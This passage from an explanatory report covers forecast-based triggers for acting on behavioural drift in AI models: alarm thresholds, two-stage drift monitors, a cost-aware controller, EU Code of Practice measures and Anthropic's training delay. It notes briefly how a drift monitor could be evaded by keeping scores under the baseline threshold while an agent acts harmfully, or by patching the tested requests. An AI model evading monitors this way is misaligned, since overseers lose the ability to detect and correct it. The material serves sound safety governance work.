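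A tighter filter can wait, because the company can have one working within a week. If the cost ratio is again 0.2, the company should tighten the filter when the rate reaches about 2.6% if the rate is rising linearly, or 2.3% if it is rising exponentially. Acting earlier might also be reasonable, because a filter is easy to loosen again and prevents some harm every week it runs, even while the rate is below the threshold.

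Having the filter ready also makes retraining less urgent, because the filter can be used if the rate crosses the threshold before the retrained model is finished. Suppose this cuts the harm of being late from $250,000 to $100,000. The ratio for retraining then rises to 0.5, and even the exponential forecast of 44% no longer justifies starting in week 10. It may therefore be more useful to spend an hour checking that the filter works than a week improving the forecast.

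Rollback is fast enough that a forecast adds little. After a bad update like the one to GPT-4o, the company should confirm the result with a second test and then roll back at once, without waiting for the formal trigger. Against slow drift, a rollback gains time but has a major drawback, because it also undoes improvements.

The forecast matters most for retraining, because the metric can cross its threshold before retraining is finished. Retraining is also expensive and can make the assistant worse in ways that nobody notices until after release. The company should start early when inexpensive first steps are available, the cause of the drift is likely to persist, and most of the harm comes from the answers themselves. Waiting is easier to justify if the cause might be a setting the company can undo, or if a new version will soon replace the assistant.

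Withdrawal works immediately but takes the assistant away from everyone who uses it properly. A crossing forecast for five weeks away would rarely justify that, since the company could still withdraw the assistant the day before. The exception is a failure so harmful that a single case would be a disaster, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon. The ratio is then tiny, and even a 1% chance may be too much. Waiting for a percentage to reach a threshold would make little sense. The company could begin by switching off only the feature or the group of accounts where the danger lies.

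## How can early action be written into monitoring rules?

Whether the invented company should start its repair in week 10 depends on a cost ratio, a choice between two curves, and the chance of finding a faulty prompt. The people who estimate these things may also want to protect a product launch. The company can trust their judgment, require them to wait for the formal trigger, or specify in advance which forecast requires them to act.

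### Fixed triggers and judgment

The main advantage of the formal trigger is that everyone can see when it applies. The company must respond if the assistant complies with at least 60 of the 2,000 requests. Engineers can plan around the rule, an auditor can check it against a single count, and a manager who would rather wait has little to argue about. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar case about the pace of AI development. After Anthropic temporarily changed its pace, he told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

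The argument for using judgment is that the trigger starts a four-week repair four weeks too late. The trigger also doesn't respond to harm below 3.0% or to anything the test doesn't measure. For example, the testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update had no measurement to support them. But OpenAI also used its judgment when it launched the update despite their doubts, so allowing people to act early doesn't ensure that they will.

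AI companies may also wait to act until something has gone wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach at the AI platform Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### A trigger based on the forecast

A compromise is to add a second trigger, based on the forecast. For the assistant, the two rules could be:

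1. If the chance that the true rate will reach 3.0% within five weeks is above 20%, start retraining this week.
2. If the measured rate reaches 3.0%, start retraining whatever the forecast.

The 20% and the five weeks come from the previous section. If the rule covered only the four-week lead time, and not the week until the next review, it would first apply in week 13 instead of week 12 on the straight-line forecast.

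The second rule is needed because an update can push the rate over the threshold without warning, and the forecasting model may be wrong. With both rules in place, a forecast can trigger an earlier response but can't delay one.

Outsiders can check a forecast trigger almost as easily as a fixed one, because anyone with the weekly counts and the code can reproduce the forecast. But the company has to decide what goes into the calculation before it sees the results.

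| What to fix | A choice for the assistant | How someone could bend it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Compliance rate, scored by one grader | Switch to a more lenient grader |
| Test set | 2,000 requests that a separate team keeps | Train on the requests, or drop the hard ones |
| Model class | Straight line and exponential, with equal weight | Use whichever gives the lower chance |
| Probability level | 20% within five weeks | Revise the cost estimates after seeing the forecast |
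| Data window | All results since the last major update | Call a minor update major and discard the old results |
| Responder | The head of safety | Give the job to someone whose launch would suffer |
| Override | Two named people, in writing, for one week | Renew the exception every week |

The choice of model class matters most. As the previous section showed, the rule would first apply in week 12 with the straight line alone but in week 9 with the exponential alone. If the two were averaged, it would apply in week 10. A manager could delay it by two weeks by insisting on the straight line in week 10, and nobody could prove that choice wrong.

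The choice of data window leaves almost as much room for discretion. Even if the true rate climbs steadily, a line fitted to only the last five weekly results would show no rise about one time in seven. Discarding older results is sometimes right because they can mislead after an update, so the rule has to define in advance which updates justify discarding them.

Repeating a test can also distort the forecast. If staff are allowed to rerun a test after a high result and keep the lower of the two, the recorded result will be about 0.17 points too low on average, which hides almost two weeks of drift. A second test is a good idea, but the company should average the two results.

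The probability level is only as reliable as the cost estimates used to set it. If a manager raises the estimated cost of starting now from $50,000 to $125,000, the level rises from 20% to 50%, and even the exponential forecast of 44% in week 10 no longer triggers a repair.

None of this requires dishonesty. Someone who wants the launch to go ahead may sincerely find the straight line more convincing.

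The company still needs a way to override the rule, such as when engineers discover a bug in the grader on the day the rule applies. But delaying a response should be harder than starting one early. One person could have the authority to start early, while a delay could require two signatures and a written reason, and expire at the next review.

### Why a good rule often looks wrong

A monitoring rule might trigger early action when the forecast chance of a crossing in the next five weeks reaches 20%. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and nobody intervenes, about four in five alarms at that level will pass without a crossing, and there is a 33% chance that five separate alarms in a row will all do so. Successful repairs will make the alarms look even less accurate, because they prevent some of the crossings.

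Staff who don't expect false alarms may conclude that the rule is broken and stop taking it seriously. Suppose a sensitive monitor catches 90% of real crossings in time but raises so many false alarms that staff ignore half of its warnings. They will then respond to only 45% of the crossings. A stricter monitor that catches 70% would do better if staff always acted on its warnings.

The company can tell staff how many false alarms to expect and judge the rule by its long-run accuracy instead of its latest alarm. It can also keep the first response small, so that a false alarm wastes little time or money.

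### Soft and hard flags

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a two-stage response for the AI agents that banks and other financial institutions use. Their monitor converts each agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers. It then compares the average of the latest 100 runs with the average of a set of approved runs, and the difference between them is the drift score. If $\delta$ is the alarm level, the response is:

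- **Soft flag**, for a score between $\delta$ and $1.5\delta$: the agent keeps working while a person reviews a sample of its reasoning.
- **Hard flag**, for a score above $1.5\delta$ or a soft flag that lasts too long: the agent goes offline, along with every agent that depends on it, until it passes a full validation.

Narayanan and Nagaraj argue against using a single level, because a low one would take healthy agents offline and a high one would delay the detection of real drift. With two levels, most false alarms lead only to a review.

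The study also shows how easily a badly matched baseline can ruin an alarm. The random difference between two averages depends on

$$\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs in each. For the most critical agents, the monitor compares 500 approved runs with 100 recent ones, which gives 0.012. A common shortcut for setting $\delta$ is to split the approved runs in half and compare the halves. That gives only 0.008, so the shortcut expects much less random variation than the monitor will meet in use. As a result, healthy agents exceeded a level meant for a 5% false-alarm rate about 90% of the time.

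For the least critical agents, which need only 50 approved runs, the same shortcut makes $\delta$ too high. One agent that had drifted received only a soft flag. The remedy is to set $\delta$ using repeated samples of the same sizes that the monitor will compare in use. The invented company would make a similar mistake if it judged single weekly results by the scatter of four-week averages, which is half the scatter of single weeks.

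With the correct $\delta$, the monitor classified all 17 test agents correctly. But the test was a simulation that used artificial numbers in place of a language model's reasoning. The ten healthy agents scored between about 0.6 and 0.9 times $\delta$, and the seven that had drifted scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times $\delta$. No agent scored in the soft range, so the test gives little evidence of how well the soft flag works or how the monitor would handle gradual drift.

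False alarms could keep reviewers busy even when the monitor works as designed. Narayanan and Nagaraj accept false-alarm rates of 5%, 1% and 10% for their three classes of agents, from most to least critical. With four, six and seven agents in those classes, a healthy system would produce about one false alarm per monitoring round. Nearly three-quarters of these would come from the least critical agents, so lowering the accepted rate for that class would save the most work.

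The company could likewise set two levels for its forecast, starting the $15,000 of preparatory work described in the previous section at 6% and retraining at 20%. On the straight-line forecast, staff would collect training examples in week 10 and begin retraining in week 12. If the week-10 alarm turned out to be false, the company would have spent $15,000 instead of paying for a full repair.

Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that someone who knows the baseline could keep the score below $\delta$ while making an agent behave harmfully. A published forecast trigger has the same weakness, because staff could patch the tested requests until the forecast fell to 19%. Occasional tests with new requests would make such patching harder to hide.

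### Choosing a response on a budget

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* presents a system that chooses among several responses and accounts for their costs. Retraining costs 12 units, a rollback 1.5, and handing cases to a person 0.3. Checking the correct answer for one case costs 0.05, and the total number of checks is limited. After a rollback or retraining, the system has to wait before repeating that action.

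The system checks a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. With 95% probability, the bound stays above the true rate throughout the run. While the bound is at or below 20%, the system may use only minor responses. Once it exceeds 20%, the system immediately hands cases to people and schedules a rollback or retraining.

The researchers tested this on two sets of real images, replayed as if arriving live, and on one artificial stream. None of the tests involved a language model. The table gives the results for medical images from several hospitals.

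| Policy | Safety violations | Steps to recover | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Adapt constantly | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Controller without the bound | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Controller with the bound | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

The alarm-only policy detected the drift after 22 steps and the full controller after 20. The full controller did better because of how it responded after detection. It also had at most one violation on the other two streams, compared with 63 and 52 for the alarm-only policy. However, these results depend on the assumption that handing cases to people costs only a fortieth as much as retraining, which would be unrealistic for a chatbot with millions of users.

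The controller responds to the current error rate and doesn't forecast a crossing, but a rule based on an upper bound can still lead to early action. If the company responded whenever an ordinary 95% upper bound on its weekly result exceeded 3.0%, it would act once the measured rate reached about 2.4%. The straight line reaches that rate in week 14, two weeks before the last chance to start the repair.

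But this margin depends on the test's sample size, not on how long the repair takes. Although a test with 20,000 requests a week would be more accurate, the same rule wouldn't trigger action until the metric reached about 2.8% in week 18, which is too late. A forecast trigger avoids this problem because the rule includes the lead time.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for AI developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce those obligations were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers the models that pose the largest risks.

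Under Measure 1.1, a company that signs must estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Under Measure 3.5, it must also make its best efforts to gather relevant information by monitoring models after release.

These forecasts also concern a crossing, but by a company's future models rather than by one drifting model. Companies must base the tiers on capabilities, such as what a model could help someone build. They may also include propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave. Because propensities are optional, a company could meet this forecasting duty without forecasting a compliance rate.

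Measure 4.2 is closer to a forecast trigger. Under it, a company must act if its risks are unacceptable or if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they soon will be. The Code gives no probability for "reasonably foreseeable" and no number of weeks for "soon", so companies have to interpret both. The invented company could define "soon" as its lead time plus one review interval, and "reasonably foreseeable" as a 20% chance.

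Companies must also leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, but it lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the things to consider. A company that had backtested its forecasts would have evidence for how large to make the margin.

Drift can also create a reporting duty. Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its report to the EU's AI Office if a change in a model's propensities materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable, even if the change hasn't happened yet. For a company's most capable models, updates are otherwise generally due at least every six months. The assistant's metric could rise from 1.0% to 3.0% between two scheduled reports.

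Measure 8.1 of the Code also addresses who should be responsible. One way to satisfy it is to put risk monitoring under an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. That would prevent the conflict of interest that arises when the person who must act on a forecast is also responsible for a product launch.

The AI Office discussed monitoring with signatories in July 2026 and presented ways to use data on how people use released models, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which apply when a company considers advancing its models' capabilities because competitors may be deploying unsafe ones. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Such overrides are hard to limit because a company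 may often be able to point to a competitor.

### Company frameworks

The companies' own safety frameworks also mostly concern the capabilities of new models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares several of them with the Code, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. xAI's limits on dishonesty and on answers to restricted queries, described at the start, are closer to an action threshold for a behavioral metric.

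Companies can also start from METR's (2025) sample framework, which is based mainly on the Code and includes trigger points for evaluations and estimates of when models will reach higher risk tiers. METR doesn't recommend the framework or consider it state of the art. It has no forecast trigger for drift, so a company that wanted one would have to add it.

These frameworks would also need to define the baselines and "deviation thresholds" that participants in NIST's workshops asked for, because a forecast trigger can't work without them.

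### Anthropic's training delay

The clearest recent example of early action by an AI developer didn't involve a formal trigger. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the delay.

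Unlike OpenAI's pause, which followed a breach, this decision shows that a company can act before it has to. But the company relied on its own judgment of its standards, so outsiders can't easily use the decision to predict the next delay.

The delay may also have much less effect than its length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, because other research and development continues during the six weeks. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure comes from a model of AI progress and doesn't measure how much the extra time improves security or alignment, which was the delay's stated purpose. A company that repairs a drifting assistant should likewise judge the repair by how far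 the compliance rate falls, not by how long the work takes.

Anthropic is also trying a fixed rule of waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping to this rule throughout the period of rapid progress the group expects would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Outsiders could check such a rule more easily than a decision based on the company's own standards, because it depends on the calendar.

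Amodei proposes legally required waiting periods that start at 60 to 90 days and that a government agency could extend. The agency could use its judgment to add caution without weakening the rule. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports that power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.
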